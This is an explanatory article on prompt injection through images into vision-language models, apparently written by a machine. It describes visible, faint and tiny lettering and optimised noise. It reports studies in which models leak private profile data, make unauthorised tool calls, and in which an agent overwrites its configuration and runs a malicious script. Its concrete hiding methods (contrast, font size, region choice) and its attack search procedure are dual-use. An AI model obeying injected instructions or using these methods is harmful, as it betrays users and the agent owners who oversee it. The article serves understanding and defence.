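# Prompt injection through images: visible text, invisible text and optimised noise

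## What is prompt injection through images?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a language model. The attacker places instructions in material that the model processes, and the model follows them instead of, or in addition to, its user's request. This material can be a picture if the model is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text together and produces text or tool calls (commands to other software). Several people showed this with OpenAI's GPT-4V in October 2023, soon after ChatGPT users gained access to it. Willison (2025) describes one demonstration in *Prompt injection*, a running series of posts. Meet Patel uploaded a white picture containing an instruction, in black lettering, to say hello rather than describe the image. Patel then asked for a description, and GPT-4V replied "Hello".

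The lettering was the payload, meaning the instruction or signal that an attacker writes or hides in an image. The description was the benign task, meaning what the legitimate user asked the model to do. Patel was both attacker and user. When a third party supplies the material and the user doesn't know about the payload, the attack is an indirect prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate. The candidate never uses the recruiter's system directly. A scanned receipt or a screenshot of a web page could carry the same kind of text.

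Jailbreaking is a different attack, although people often use the terms interchangeably. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants the model to produce something that its safety training forbids. Someone who photographs a forbidden question to get it past a filter on typed text is jailbreaking. By Willison's test, an attack is prompt injection only if an application joins trusted and untrusted text in one prompt. The US standards agency NIST classed jailbreaking as "direct" prompt injection in a 2024 report, but Willison called this a misclassification. The two overlap in practice because many chat products keep part of their safety rules in the prompt, where an injected instruction can override them. The distinction matters when reading experiments, because a jailbreaker's typed request and picture serve the same goal, whereas an injected picture usually has to divert the model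 from a benign task.

### From file to tokens

An uploaded image passes through several other programs before it reaches a neural network. A decoder first turns the file, such as a PNG or JPEG, into a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. Some formats add an alpha channel, a fourth value that stores how transparent each pixel is. Vision encoders generally accept only the three colours, so the software flattens the image by blending the pixels onto a background colour or discarding the alpha values. It then resizes the image to the dimensions the encoder expects, or cuts a large image into tiles. Attackers can exploit both flattening and resizing, because the resulting image may differ from the one a person saw on screen.

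The rest of the path is easiest to follow in an early open model such as LLaVA 1.0, from 2023. Its vision encoder, the part of a VLM that turns image patches into vectors, takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and divides it into 16 rows of 16 patches, or 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. Each patch holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values, and the encoder returns one vector per patch. Each vector can also include information from the rest of the image, because the encoder's layers let every patch draw on all the others. The vectors are the wrong length for the language model, so a projection (in LLaVA 1.0 a single matrix of learned weights) converts them. The language model then receives them as 256 visual tokens.

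Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation*, write this path compactly. The encoder f_vis maps the image x_v to t_v = f_vis(x_v), and the projection f_w gives e_v = f_w(t_v). The user's words x_p become text tokens e_p. The language model then receives

e = [e_v; e_p],

a single list with the visual tokens in front and the text tokens behind. It writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on the whole list and on the answer so far. If the user types a question of 20 tokens, 256 of the 276 positions in the list come from the picture.

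Other designs process images differently. Alibaba's Qwen2-VL (2024) accepts images at varying resolutions and merges each two-by-two block of neighbouring patches, so a picture of the same size yields 64 visual tokens. DeepMind's Flamingo (2022) feeds the image separately into inner layers of the language model instead of adding it to the list. Developers of the leading commercial VLMs have mostly not published their architectures, so outsiders can only suppose that they work similarly.

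### Data and instructions in one list

Nothing in that list reliably marks the contents of the picture as data. Qwen2-VL puts one special token before an image and another after it, and chat models enclose each message in tags that name its role, such as user or tool. These markers identify the picture's position or the channel it came through, but they don't force the model to treat words inside the picture as content to report rather than instructions to follow. A picture that the user uploads typically arrives under the user's own tag, beside the real request.

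David C contrasts this with databases, where a programmer can pass a value so that the database engine will never run it as a command. A language model has no equivalent, because it uses every part of its input only to predict the next token. Companies therefore try to teach models to separate commands from data. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that ranks instructions by their source. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 version, gives the order as platform, developer, user, guideline, with untrusted data ignored by default. This ranking helps only to the extent that the model can tell where each piece of text came from.

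Experiments on text suggest that models are bad at using role tags to tell where text came from. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained small classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activations, which role tag enclosed a piece of text. They put identical text in different tags, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. They then wrapped an entire conversation with the open model gpt-oss-20b in user tags, including the model's own reasoning. The style of the reasoning passages overrode the tags, and the classifiers still gave them an 85% probability of being the model's reasoning, the same as under the correct tags. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. Ye and colleagues did not test images, and visual tokens may well behave differently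 from typed words.

A model can read a sentence in a picture without obeying it. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which several vision language models (VLMs) were given a photograph of a tiger with an instruction written on it. All of them could recognise the text, but only the larger ones, Llava-72B, Qwen-VL-Max and GPT-4/4o, followed it correctly. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) suspect that VLMs get less training in following instructions from images than from typed text, and so may treat lettering as part of the document. If so, their resistance to written instructions in images is a by-product of training, and the next model may not have it.

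When software runs a separate OCR step (optical character recognition, which extracts text from an image), the language model receives only a string of characters. Noise in the pixels rarely survives that conversion as a usable message, text that the OCR program misses never reaches the model, and the developer can log the string, search it or put it in quotation marks. An instruction that does get through becomes an ordinary text injection. When a VLM reads the pixels directly, no such string exists unless the model writes one out, so a filter on the text prompt can't detect an instruction in the image. Using a VLM as the OCR program does not fully restore these protections. Willison worries that a language model set to transcribe may act on a sentence that looks like an instruction and leave it out of the transcript.

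### Three routes into the model

Attacks through images differ in where the model's reading of the image diverges from the person's. In attacks that rely on **attention**, both see the same words, but the person ignores them as a caption, a sign or small print, while the model takes them as an instruction. Johann Rehberger's demonstration from October 2023, which Willison also describes, used a cartoon robot with speech bubbles. GPT-4V followed the text in the bubbles and put a summary of the user's earlier conversation into a web address, which sent it to a server that Rehberger controlled. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier studies often call visual prompt injection a "typographic attack". A typographic attack misleads a model with written words in the picture, which need not be an instruction and can be as simple as a false label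 on an object.

The **visibility** route uses content that is in the file but that the person cannot see. Riley Goodside showed GPT-4V what looked like a blank white square and asked what it said. The square contained off-white lettering, and the model answered that it did not know, then mentioned a sale at the cosmetics chain Sephora. The payload is still text and the model reads it as text, but the person misses it because of the limits of their eyes or screen.

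On the route of **representation** there may be no text at all. The attacker uses gradient descent, a step-by-step numerical search, to compute small changes to the pixels that make the vision encoder produce vectors with a meaning of the attacker's choosing. A person sees faint noise, or nothing unusual. In the notation of Yang and colleagues, the attacker looks for a change Δ_v to the image such that

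M(x_p, x_v + Δ_v) = y_t,

where M is the model, x_p the user's unchanged request and y_t the answer that the attacker wants. A perturbation budget, often written epsilon, caps the change to any pixel. Yang and colleagues set a base budget of 16/255, about 6% of the brightness range, and let it vary across the picture around that average. An adversarial patch drops the cap and confines the changes to a small region, which people can then see but cannot read.

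Not every such change should be called prompt injection. If noise makes a model mistake a dog for a sheep but the model still answers the user's question, the attacker has changed the evidence but not the task. Yang and colleagues use their term "cross-modal prompt injection" only for images that change how the model interprets the request itself. Many papers use "prompt injection" more loosely.

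Some attacks combine written instructions with optimisation. ATPI, which Yang and colleagues compare with their own method, writes an instruction into the image and then optimises its colour, size and position. CoTTA, which Chen and colleagues tested, starts from a picture of the written instruction and computes faint noise that makes the encoder represent another image more like that picture.

### What the attacker knows and controls

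A white-box attacker has the target model's weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker can use only its inputs and outputs. CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits* summarises these as full knowledge and limited access. Much of the research falls between these extremes. The attacker prepares an image on a surrogate, an open model that stands in for the closed one, and hopes the attack will transfer, meaning that it will also work on a model, prompt or image it wasn't prepared for.

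Attacks described as "black-box" differ in the effort they take and in what the attacker knows and controls. In the attack by Yang and colleagues, the attacker does all the work offline on open models, but knows the user's exact request and the original image. In the attack by Chen and colleagues, the attacker sends trial images to the target itself, 32 at a time for up to 50 rounds, or as many as 1,600 tries at one goal. Knowing the request helps there too. Chen and colleagues succeeded against GPT-5.5 in 47% of cases when they tuned the wording to the user's question and document, and in 30% when they moved the same wording to another document with another question. Some methods, including CrossInject, also alter the typed prompt, which an outsider who supplies only a picture could not do.

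### Why success rates do not compare

Most studies report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that meet the study's own definition of success, and the result depends heavily on that definition. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, critically examined a published comparison of two jailbreaks on Llama 2 13B Chat, which scored 0.89 and 0.31. The lower-scoring method got one response per prompt, while the higher-scoring one got 392, from which a scoring model picked the most promising. If a single try works with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 0.01 and K = 392, that chance is 0.98, so a method that fails on 99% of single tries can still have a near-perfect ASR.

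The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded adds its own error to the reported attack success rate (ASR). If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes, then the expected ASR is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α). Two equally vulnerable models can therefore get different scores, even when the judge is right 80% of the time on both. For example, if α is 0.5 for both models, a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the first give an expected ASR of 0.60, while a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the second give 0.46.

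Studies of images have their own problem with the benign task, the user's request that an injection is meant to override. In *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026), the typed prompt is "Follow the instructions in the image", and the three commercial models run with their guardrails off. The instructions in the image don't compete with another request, so the experiment is closer to jailbreaking. Yang and colleagues include a competing request, but the attacker only needs the model to name an animal or an object, so one word can count as success. Their average success rate of 66% covers six open models whose results varied widely. On one set of photographs, the rate was 96% for BLIP-2 and 13% for the more recent Qwen2.5-VL.

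Chen and colleagues set a much harder test. The user asks an ordinary question about a scanned document, and the attack succeeds only if the model issues a real tool call with the attacker's exact function name and arguments. Saying that it will make the call doesn't count. None of the four earlier methods they tried succeeded more than 18% of the time on Claude-Opus-4.7, GPT-5.5 or Gemini-3.1-Pro, and two that rely on optimised noise never succeeded. Their own method reached 47%, 47% and 85% respectively. Repetition matters as much here as it did for the jailbreaks: on Claude-Opus-4.7 the opening wording worked in 4% of cases, and the rate reached 47% only after the search. The 47% figure is relevant to an attacker who can rehearse against the same model in private, but 4% is a better guide to a stranger's first attempt.

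## Why do models obey text that people see but ignore?

Written words could mislead image models before those models could take instructions at all. In January 2021 OpenAI announced CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits a picture. One encoder turns the picture into a vector, a second encoder does the same for the caption, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

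s(x, c) = f(x) · g(c) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖g(c)‖),

where x is the picture, c the caption, f the image encoder and g the text encoder. To classify a photograph, a user writes one caption for each possible label and picks the caption with the highest score. LLaVA later took over CLIP's image encoder, so CLIP's weaknesses are relevant to VLMs too.

In the best-known failure, CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten note saying "iPod" on it as an iPod. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* shows photographs of the apple with and without the note. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) traced such errors to units in the image encoder that respond to a concept in any form. One unit responds to both pictures of piggy banks and the string "$$$", so printing dollar signs over a photo of a dog can make CLIP classify the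 dog as a piggy bank.

To measure the effect, Goh and colleagues printed a word eight times, always at the same positions, on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. They counted an attack as successful if the target class became the model's top answer. Printing "pizza" over a chihuahua raised the probability of "pizza" to 83.7% and lowered that of "chihuahua" from 17.5% to 1.5%. The best attacks succeeded 97% of the time and changed only about 7% of the pixels. Others were much weaker, such as "meow", which made "Siamese cat" the top answer in 46.5% of cases. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a summary for general readers, pointed out that the attack needs only pen and paper.

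### Why CLIP learned to read

CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images from the internet. Training raised the score of each true image-caption pair and lowered the scores of mismatched pairs. Many images online are book covers, posters, slides or advertisements, and their captions often repeat the words printed on them. For those pairs, reading the words is an easy way to find the right caption, and training rewards it as much as recognising the object.

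Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, measured how often captions repeat words shown in the image in LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned images. Their text-detection software found writing in 54.6% of the images, and in about 60% of those, the caption contained at least one of the words in the picture. When they erased the writing, the average score OpenAI's CLIP gave the image-caption pairs fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Erasing areas of similar shape elsewhere lowered it only to 0.326.

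LAION's curators had used CLIP itself to discard pairs with low scores, so the data behind these counts would naturally contain the kind of pair that CLIP scores highly. Lin and colleagues avoided much of this problem in a further experiment by training new CLIP models on different subsets of the data. The models that saw mostly captions repeating printed words became good at spotting text but lost most of their general ability to match pictures with descriptions.

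Newer models resist false labels much better. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, took 1,162 photographs of everyday objects beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. They asked each model to choose between the object and the word. The CLIP encoder used in LLaVA was right 99% of the time when the writing was covered and 34% when it was visible. LLaVA 1.6 with 13 billion parameters fell from 99% to 58%, but the version with 34 billion parameters, which uses the same encoder, still got 85% right. GPT-4o (the August 2024 version) lost less than 3 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4 lost about 8.

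A better language model can evidently make up for an encoder that confuses written words with the things they name. Size alone doesn't explain this, though, since the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision did worse than the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA. In a preliminary test, replacing LLaVA's encoder with a more resistant one didn't clearly improve the results.

### From false labels to instructions

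An instruction in a picture changes what the model does with the picture, whereas a false label gives it wrong evidence about what the picture shows. To follow an instruction, the model has to read a whole sentence. GPT-4V did this in demonstrations in October 2023, when it said hello on command and leaked a conversation. Willison (2023), in *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V*, attributed this to gullibility. Language models are useful because they follow instructions, but they cannot reliably tell good instructions from bad ones, however the instructions reach them.

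The demonstrations were single successes, so they didn't show how often the attack works. Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues (2024) made a first estimate in *Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking*. They took 500 photographs from a dataset that lists many possible tasks for each image, and picked two of each photograph's tasks at random. They typed one as the user's request and wrote the other in a white margin above the photograph, after a sentence telling the model to disregard its earlier instruction. They counted an attack as successful only if the model did the task in the margin correctly and didn't do the user's request.

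GPT-4V switched tasks in 17.0% of cases and then answered correctly 93% of the time, which gives a success rate of 15.8%. Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision reached 6.6%, and the three open models, LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and BLIP-2, stayed below 2%. A system prompt telling GPT-4V to ignore instructions in the image cut its rate to 1.8%. GPT-4 and GPT-4V served as judges. Human review matched their judgments 88% of the time on which task the model had done, but only 69% on whether the answer was correct.

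The models that read best were also the easiest to hijack. Kimura and colleagues tested each model on questions that required reading 100 to 150 characters in an image, about the length of their injections, and found a correlation of 0.861 between reading accuracy and attack success. With only five models, this shows little more than that the two commercial ones both read better and followed the injected instructions more often. The result is consistent with the tiger photograph described earlier, on which only the larger models followed the written instruction. Greater ability therefore helped models recognise a false label but also made them more vulnerable to written instructions, because they could read and follow them.

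Reading ability was only part of the explanation even then. All five models switched tasks more often when the same instruction was given as typed text, even GPT-4V, which could read the margin accurately.

### Why people overlook the text

People read an image with a purpose. Someone who opens a scanned invoice to find the total skips the fax header, the stamp and the printer's line at the bottom. They also know from experience what certain kinds of text are for. A watermark usually names a photo agency, a banner across a web page is probably an advertisement or a cookie notice, and the labels on menus and buttons only matter to someone who wants to click on them. People may well see all these words, but they dismiss them because the words seem unrelated to the task or addressed to someone else.

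The vision encoder converts the parts of a page that people skip, such as the margins, into vectors just as it converts the rest, and the language model receives them all. Later layers can give some visual tokens more weight than others, but they won't necessarily give little weight to a header that contains a command. An attacker can therefore use ordinary visible text, as long as it sits where people expect something unimportant. When an agent takes its own screenshots, a person may never see them.

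### A more practical attack

The experiment by Kimura and colleagues asked for a harmless answer to another question about the same photograph. Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether an image could make a current commercial model do something harmful, and set four requirements for a practical attack:

- The user has made a real, specific request, so the injection has to compete with it.
- The attacker can change only the image, and not the typed prompt, the system prompt, the list of tools or the earlier conversation.
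- The attacker has chosen a particular result in advance. Confusing the model or making its answers worse is not enough.
- The attack works through the model's public interface, without its weights or gradients.

They judged that no earlier method met all four against current models. Their own attack, Repeat-After-Me, first changes the wording of the injection. In an ordinary injection, the attacker describes a new task and tries to persuade the model to do it instead of the user's. In Repeat-After-Me, the attacker asks the model to begin its response with a particular string. To get a tool call, the attacker uses the complete call with its arguments. To get a secret they don't know, the attacker uses the start of a sentence that would naturally continue with the secret.

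Since each new token depends on the answer so far, a model that has produced the first half of a disclosure is more likely to complete it. The model can also follow the request and still do the user's task. In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly answered the user's question about a form, then summarised the suspension of the user's nursing licence, a detail from a fictional profile that its system prompt told it to keep private.

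The second part of the method is an automated search. An attacker model, Claude Opus 4.6, writes 32 variants of the injection. The software prints each variant at the top of the document and sends the document to the target model with the user's question. A judge model, also Claude Opus 4.6, scores every response from 1 to 10 for how close it came to the injection's goal, and the best variant becomes the starting point for the next round. The search stops at the first success or after 1,600 queries. Chen and colleagues chose Opus 4.6 because it was the best attacker among the models that didn't refuse the task.

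The third part is a library of 32 reusable sentences based on patterns that had worked in earlier attacks. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, extracted these patterns from the attack records. Some of the sentences are worded like compliance notices or required form fields, and others like a continuation of the user's own message.

### What the attack achieved

The tests used the first 100 distinct images from the validation set of DocVQA, a collection of scanned documents with questions about them. In the tool-call test, each document came with a different tool, such as one for paying a bill or unlocking a door. Under the system prompt, the model could use the tool only if the user's request explicitly required it. In the private-data test, the system prompt contained one of ten invented personal profiles and an instruction not to reveal it. The attacker tried to extract ten details from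 each profile, such as a health condition or a financial event.

The table gives success rates in per cent. The first four columns of figures are for exact tool calls, starting with plain written instructions, then adding the parts of Repeat-After-Me one at a time. The last column shows the full method's results for private data.

| Model | Plain instruction | Requested opening | Plus library | Plus search | Private data |
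|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 47 | 90 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 47 | 99 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 32 | 75 | 85 | 99 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24 | 78 | 85 | 96 | 100 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0 | 41 | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 1 | 29 | 51 | 85 | 82 |

Plain written instructions never revealed private data on the three commercial models. Methods that rely on optimised noise did badly on both tests.

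Asking for an opening raised the average tool-call rate across the six models from 8.7% to 31.7%, mainly because of increases on the open models and Gemini. On GPT-5.5, the new wording did slightly worse than the plain instruction. For Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the two most resistant models, nearly all the gain came from the search. In successful cases, the search took a median of 17 rounds on Claude Opus 4.7, 12 on GPT-5.5 and one on Gemini.

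It is hard to say how much the requested opening contributed on the strongest models, because Chen and colleagues did not give the plain instructions the same 1,600 tries. Some of the successful injections they print also look like plain instructions, including one on GPT-5.5 that simply asks for a transfer of $3,000 between two bank accounts. The gain from the library is also uncertain, because they added to it during the main runs and then measured its effect on the same tasks.

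As with the repeated jailbreak attempts described earlier, a search that stops at the first success will also pick up some lucky responses. The transfer tests suggest that luck isn't the main explanation. When the tuned wording was moved to another document, it worked 30% of the time on GPT-5.5, compared with 6% for the untuned opening. On Gemini, the moved wording still worked 56% of the time. Transfer between models was weaker. Injections tuned on Claude Opus 4.7 worked 20% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 39% of the time on Gemini, where the untuned opening already worked 32% of the time.

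### Position, size and contrast

Chen and colleagues normally printed the injection as one line at the top of the page, in black and as large as would fit. They then varied the position, the size and the contrast one at a time. These are the success rates for tool calls, in per cent:

| Appearance of the text | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: top, one full line, highest contrast | 47 | 47 | 85 |
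| Centre of the page | 18 | 0 | 63 |
| Left side | 1 | 14 | 36 |
| Right side | 7 | 6 | 45 |
| 8 pixels high | 7 | 5 | 76 |
| 16 pixels high | 24 | 43 | 82 |
| 24 pixels high | 32 | 39 | 70 |
| Medium contrast | 26 | 30 | 82 |
| Lowest contrast | 0 | 0 | 77 |

Claude and GPT-5.5 mostly obeyed conspicuous text and were far less likely to follow lettering that was small, faint or away from the top. Gemini, however, followed text that nearly matched the colour of the page. The results don't show whether Claude and GPT-5.5 failed to read the faint text or read it and gave it less weight. Size also matters for false labels, as Westerhoff and colleagues found that accuracy fell when the sticky note took up more of the picture. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) cites work by Balakrishnan and colleagues that also links the success of typographic attacks to font size and the visual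 quality of the text.

Changes that make text easier for a person to overlook also make it less effective against the most resistant models. Chen and colleagues argue that a single line at the top of a document still looks normal enough to pass. They did not test this with human participants, so it is unknown how many users would notice a line above their invoice asking for a bank transfer.

### The OpenClaw test

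Chen and colleagues also tried the attack on a simulated version of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, connected to a public channel on the chat service Discord. The attacker was an ordinary member of the channel who could send the agent a message and an image. OpenClaw's system prompt forbids the model from following instructions in outside data, and the software wraps messages from strangers in further warnings.

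The attacker tried to make the agent overwrite one of its configuration files, such as TOOLS.md, with a sentence permitting something its owner had not allowed. OpenClaw loads these files into the system prompt every time it starts, so a successful attack puts a stranger's sentence among the agent's most trusted instructions, where it stays until someone notices. An attack counted as successful only if the model made the exact call and wrote nothing else that might alert the people in the channel.

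With text alone, and up to 1,600 attempts to improve the wording, the attack never worked on GPT-5.5 and worked in 32% of 100 cases on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Chen and colleagues then fixed the text and optimised the image instead. The text was a simple message that imitated the end of the untrusted section, so that what followed seemed to come from the agent's owner. The combination worked in 90% of cases on GPT-5.5 and in every case on Gemini. They also sent one such image and message to a real OpenClaw agent running on Gemini in an isolated container, which downloaded and ran a malicious script.

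The test shows that an image can make an attack succeed where text alone fails. Chen and colleagues don't report a version without the message, so the test doesn't show what the image could have done alone. Much of the effect may come from the message's false claim that the owner is speaking.

### Treated as data, or just less practised?

Current models obey plain instructions in images less often than one would expect, given how well they read. They may have learned to treat words in a picture as content to describe rather than instructions to follow, in which case the resistance should last as they improve. Or they may have seen too few instructions in images to learn to obey them, in which case training on screenshots and documents could unintentionally remove the resistance.

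In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) first ruled out poor reading as the cause. They gave six VLMs a single harmless instruction, such as answering with a certain word, either typed or in an image. The models nearly always complied either way. When a typed instruction contradicted one in an image, Claude Haiku 4.5 was twice as likely to follow the typed one, and Kimi-K2.6 was 300 times as likely. This preference fits both explanations.

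They next investigated where the preference comes from by comparing models before and after instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. In Qwen3.5-9B, tuning raised the success rate of typed injections from 2.4% to 69.0%, but that of injections in images only from zero to 4.8%. One model, InternVL3.5-38B, already obeyed typed injections 50% of the time before tuning and injections in images 2.4% of the time, so some of the gap can arise earlier.

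Zhang and colleagues then trained three open models on harmless instructions presented as images, with no attacks in the training data. The success rate of injections in images rose by 13 to 19 percentage points on all three. This suggests that the models had not firmly learned to treat text in images only as data.

Research on teaching models which instructions take priority supports the same explanation. Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar (2026), in *Seeing Through Conflicts*, trained two Qwen3-VL models to put the system prompt above the user's request, using typed requests, the same requests as images, or a mixture. They tested the models on jailbreaks, including one that splits a harmful request between text and image. On the smaller model, this attack succeeded 27.0% of the time with only a cautionary prompt, 11.2% after training on text, 7.4% after training on images and 5.4% after training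 on the mixture. The text training carried over only partly to images. On the larger model, the three kinds of training differed little. The evidence is also indirect, because jailbreaks come from the user, while injected images come from a third party.

The experiments favour lack of practice as the explanation. The two explanations overlap, because a model trained mostly to describe pictures will in effect treat their text as data. But this habit seems to depend on the training mix, which developers have good reason to change if they want agents to work from screenshots. The gap between typed and image injections is also small for models that already resist typed ones. When Zhang and colleagues pooled the best attacks found by software and by human testers on a set of banking tasks, the attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in 14.3% of cases as text and 11.9% as images, and against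 GPT-5.5 in 19.0% and 16.7%.

The main limitation of Repeat-After-Me is that Chen and colleagues always placed the image in the user's own message, as if the user had uploaded it. An agent that fetches a document or takes a screenshot may instead receive the image as a tool result, and developers train models to give tool results less authority than users. Chen and colleagues expect their attack to work less well there, but did not test it. In the banking tasks, the images arrived as tool results, and the rates of 11.9% and 16.7% are well below the 47% that Repeat-After-Me reached on the same two models. The tasks, the attacks and the number of attempts also differed, so the role of the message may explain only part of the difference.

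## How faint can text be and still work?

Riley Goodside's white square from October 2023, described earlier, is still the simplest example of text that a model reads and a person misses. Goodside used off-white lettering, which Willison reproduces, to tell GPT-4V to say it didn't know and to advertise a discount. The Decoder's *To hack GPT-4's vision all you need is an image* compares the lettering to a watermark and adds that Daniel Feldman used a similar trick on a résumé.

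Goodside asked the model what was written in the square, which helped the attack because it directed the model to the hidden text, and the picture contained nothing else. An instruction hidden in an ordinary photograph or web page competes with the surrounding content and usually with a user's request.

### Why a model can read what an eye misses

In a plain white image, every pixel has the value 255 in all three colours. If an attacker writes letters at 250, they differ from the background by 2% of the range, and glare or a badly adjusted screen can easily hide them from a person. A vision encoder receives the pixel values from the file, where every pixel inside a letter is exactly 250 and every pixel outside is 255.

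The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a widely used standard, give a formula for how well text stands out to people. It first converts each colour to a relative luminance L, from 0 for black to 1 for white:

L = 0.2126 R + 0.7152 G + 0.0722 B,

where R, G and B are the amounts of red, green and blue light. The contrast between two colours is then

(L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05),

with the lighter colour on top. The 0.05 allows for room light reflecting off the screen. Black on white scores 21 to 1, identical colours score 1 to 1, and the guidelines require at least 4.5 to 1 for ordinary text. Letters at 250 on a white background score 1.04 to 1.

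Faint text is harder to detect on a photograph than on a blank square because the background varies. But an encoder can combine evidence from many pixels along the edges of a letter. Suppose the background varies randomly by about σ from pixel to pixel, and the attacker shifts every pixel in the letter by the same amount d. Averaging over n pixels reduces the random variation to σ/√n, so the shift is d√n/σ times as large as the remaining variation. With d = 5, σ = 10 and n = 100, it is 5 times as large, even though the shift is only half the variation between individual pixels. Encoders don't literally calculate this average, and real texture isn't random, but the calculation shows why a small shift is easier to detect if it is uniform.

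In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) showed eight small open models patches of filtered noise at 160 levels of contrast and asked whether each contained a pattern. The models were mostly less sensitive than people to coarse patterns, but some were more sensitive to fine ones, where human vision gets worse. This fits the explanation above, since sharp letter edges contain a lot of fine detail. The measurements are rough, because the answers also changed with the wording of the question.

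### How small can the letters be?

An attacker can also keep the contrast high and make the letters tiny. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) tested how well current models read small text. They printed random five-character codes in black on a small white label, put a red ring around the label, and placed it on grey backgrounds of different sizes. The table shows the height of capital letters, in pixels, at which each model read half the codes without a mistake. All models ran at their default settings or the equivalent.

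| Model | 1024 pixels wide | 4096 pixels wide | 8000 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4.7 | 8.1 | 14.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.2 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.2 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.3 | 4 to 6 | rejected |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.4 | 9.0 | 15.1 |

The limit rises with image size mainly because services shrink large images before the model receives them. Claude's service, for example, reduces the long side to at most 2,576 pixels. OpenAI's default keeps the full size but rejects very large images.

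On an ordinary desktop monitor, a letter 5 pixels high measures a little over a millimetre, which most people can read if they look closely. They can't if the picture is shrunk for display. If a web page fits an image 4096 pixels wide into an 800-pixel column, a letter 6.5 pixels high shrinks to about 1.3 pixels, too small to read. Claude Sonnet 5.5 could still read letters of that original size about half the time if it received the full-size file.

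These limits apply to clean print that the model is looking for. Tang and Shin (2026) found in *Hawkeye* that most models read clean digital text accurately down to about 5 pixels, but that accuracy on phone videos of packaging, books and other objects began to fall at about 20 pixels. Acting on small text is harder than reading it. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, where the typed prompt told the model to follow the image, 6-pixel lettering almost never worked on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral-Large-3 or Qwen3-VL-4B. Medium sizes worked best among those tested, which went up to 28 pixels.

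### Hiding an instruction in a photograph

Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, tried to blend instructions into photographs of everyday scenes. They attacked GPT-4-turbo, a much older model than those in the eye exam. An attack succeeded if the model gave the output the attacker wanted instead of describing the photo. The image was the only input, so no user request competed with the hidden instruction. The results measure how often the model noticed faint text and acted on it, but not how often such text would divert it from a user's task.

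The attack software first looks for a good place to write. It uses the Segment Anything Model, which divides a picture into regions such as sky, wall or pavement, and ranks the regions by three properties:

- Large regions rank higher because they can hold the whole instruction without very small letters.
- Even texture makes the letters easier for the model to read.
- The top right and bottom middle of the picture get preference because injections there had worked more often.

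In a riverside scene under a bridge, the pavement ranked first and the water second. The software then shrinks the lettering in steps of 10% until the instruction fits the best region. If the instruction doesn't fit at the smallest usable size, the software splits it across several regions from top to bottom.

Nagaraja and colleagues started with text that nobody could miss. They wrote 12 different instructions in neon purple across the middle of the photos, and these succeeded between 73% and 100% of the time. They then took eight instructions that had reached at least 90%, kept the purple, and reduced the font scale, a multiplier applied to the font's normal size. Each scale got 800 attempts:

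| Font scale | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0% |
| 0.15 | 1% |
| 0.20 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 26.75% |
| 0.30 | 37.88% |

Small size alone was therefore enough to defeat most attempts, even in a glaring colour.

The researchers compared three ways of hiding the text by colour. Pixel blending brightens each background pixel under a letter by a fixed amount, so the texture of the photo shows through. It never succeeded more than 10% of the time. Local patch colouring gives each letter the average colour of the small patch behind it, plus a brightness offset. Its success rate reached 19% with the text in one region and 25% with the text spread over several. Regional colouring gives the whole instruction one colour, the average of the entire region plus an offset, and its success rate reached 41%.

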